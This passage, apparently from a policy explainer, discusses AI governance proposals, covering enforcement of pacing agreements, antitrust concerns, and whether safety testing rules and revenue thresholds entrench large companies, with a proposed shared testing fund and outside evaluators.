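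The proposal also lacks enforcement. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay includes outside checks, whereas Kaplan's post suggests embedded evaluators. A private agreement on limits could conflict with antitrust law. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody has yet worked out what pacing would mean in practice, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody offers a better one.

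### Do these rules protect large companies?

Critics say safety rules entrench the companies that can afford to comply. If testing a model costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it on testing, while one with $50 million spends 20%.

Both Amodei's plan and California's law include thresholds to prevent this. A start-up that trains small models would be exempt from Amodei's tests, and California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. But a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up could distill a frontier model and get many of its abilities with much less computing power, so it might fall below both thresholds.

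Reducing what small companies pay for testing would be better than exempting dangerous models from it. If every developer paid 0.1% of its revenue, a company earning $50 million would pay $50,000 toward a $10 million test, and a common fund would cover the rest. The fund would also keep evaluators from depending on any one developer.

An official with the power to block models could also favor an established company by approving its models quickly and delaying a competitor's. Amodei would let the government block models only for specified risks and through a defined process. A deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would make favoritism even harder.

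A capability limit would give smaller companies a chance to catch up, but it could still favor the leaders if they designed the measure. A start-up that had to test its models on its own private code might not have enough for a reliable score, while OpenAI has years of code. The outside evaluator's secret test would remove this advantage if the evaluator tested every company's models on the same terms.
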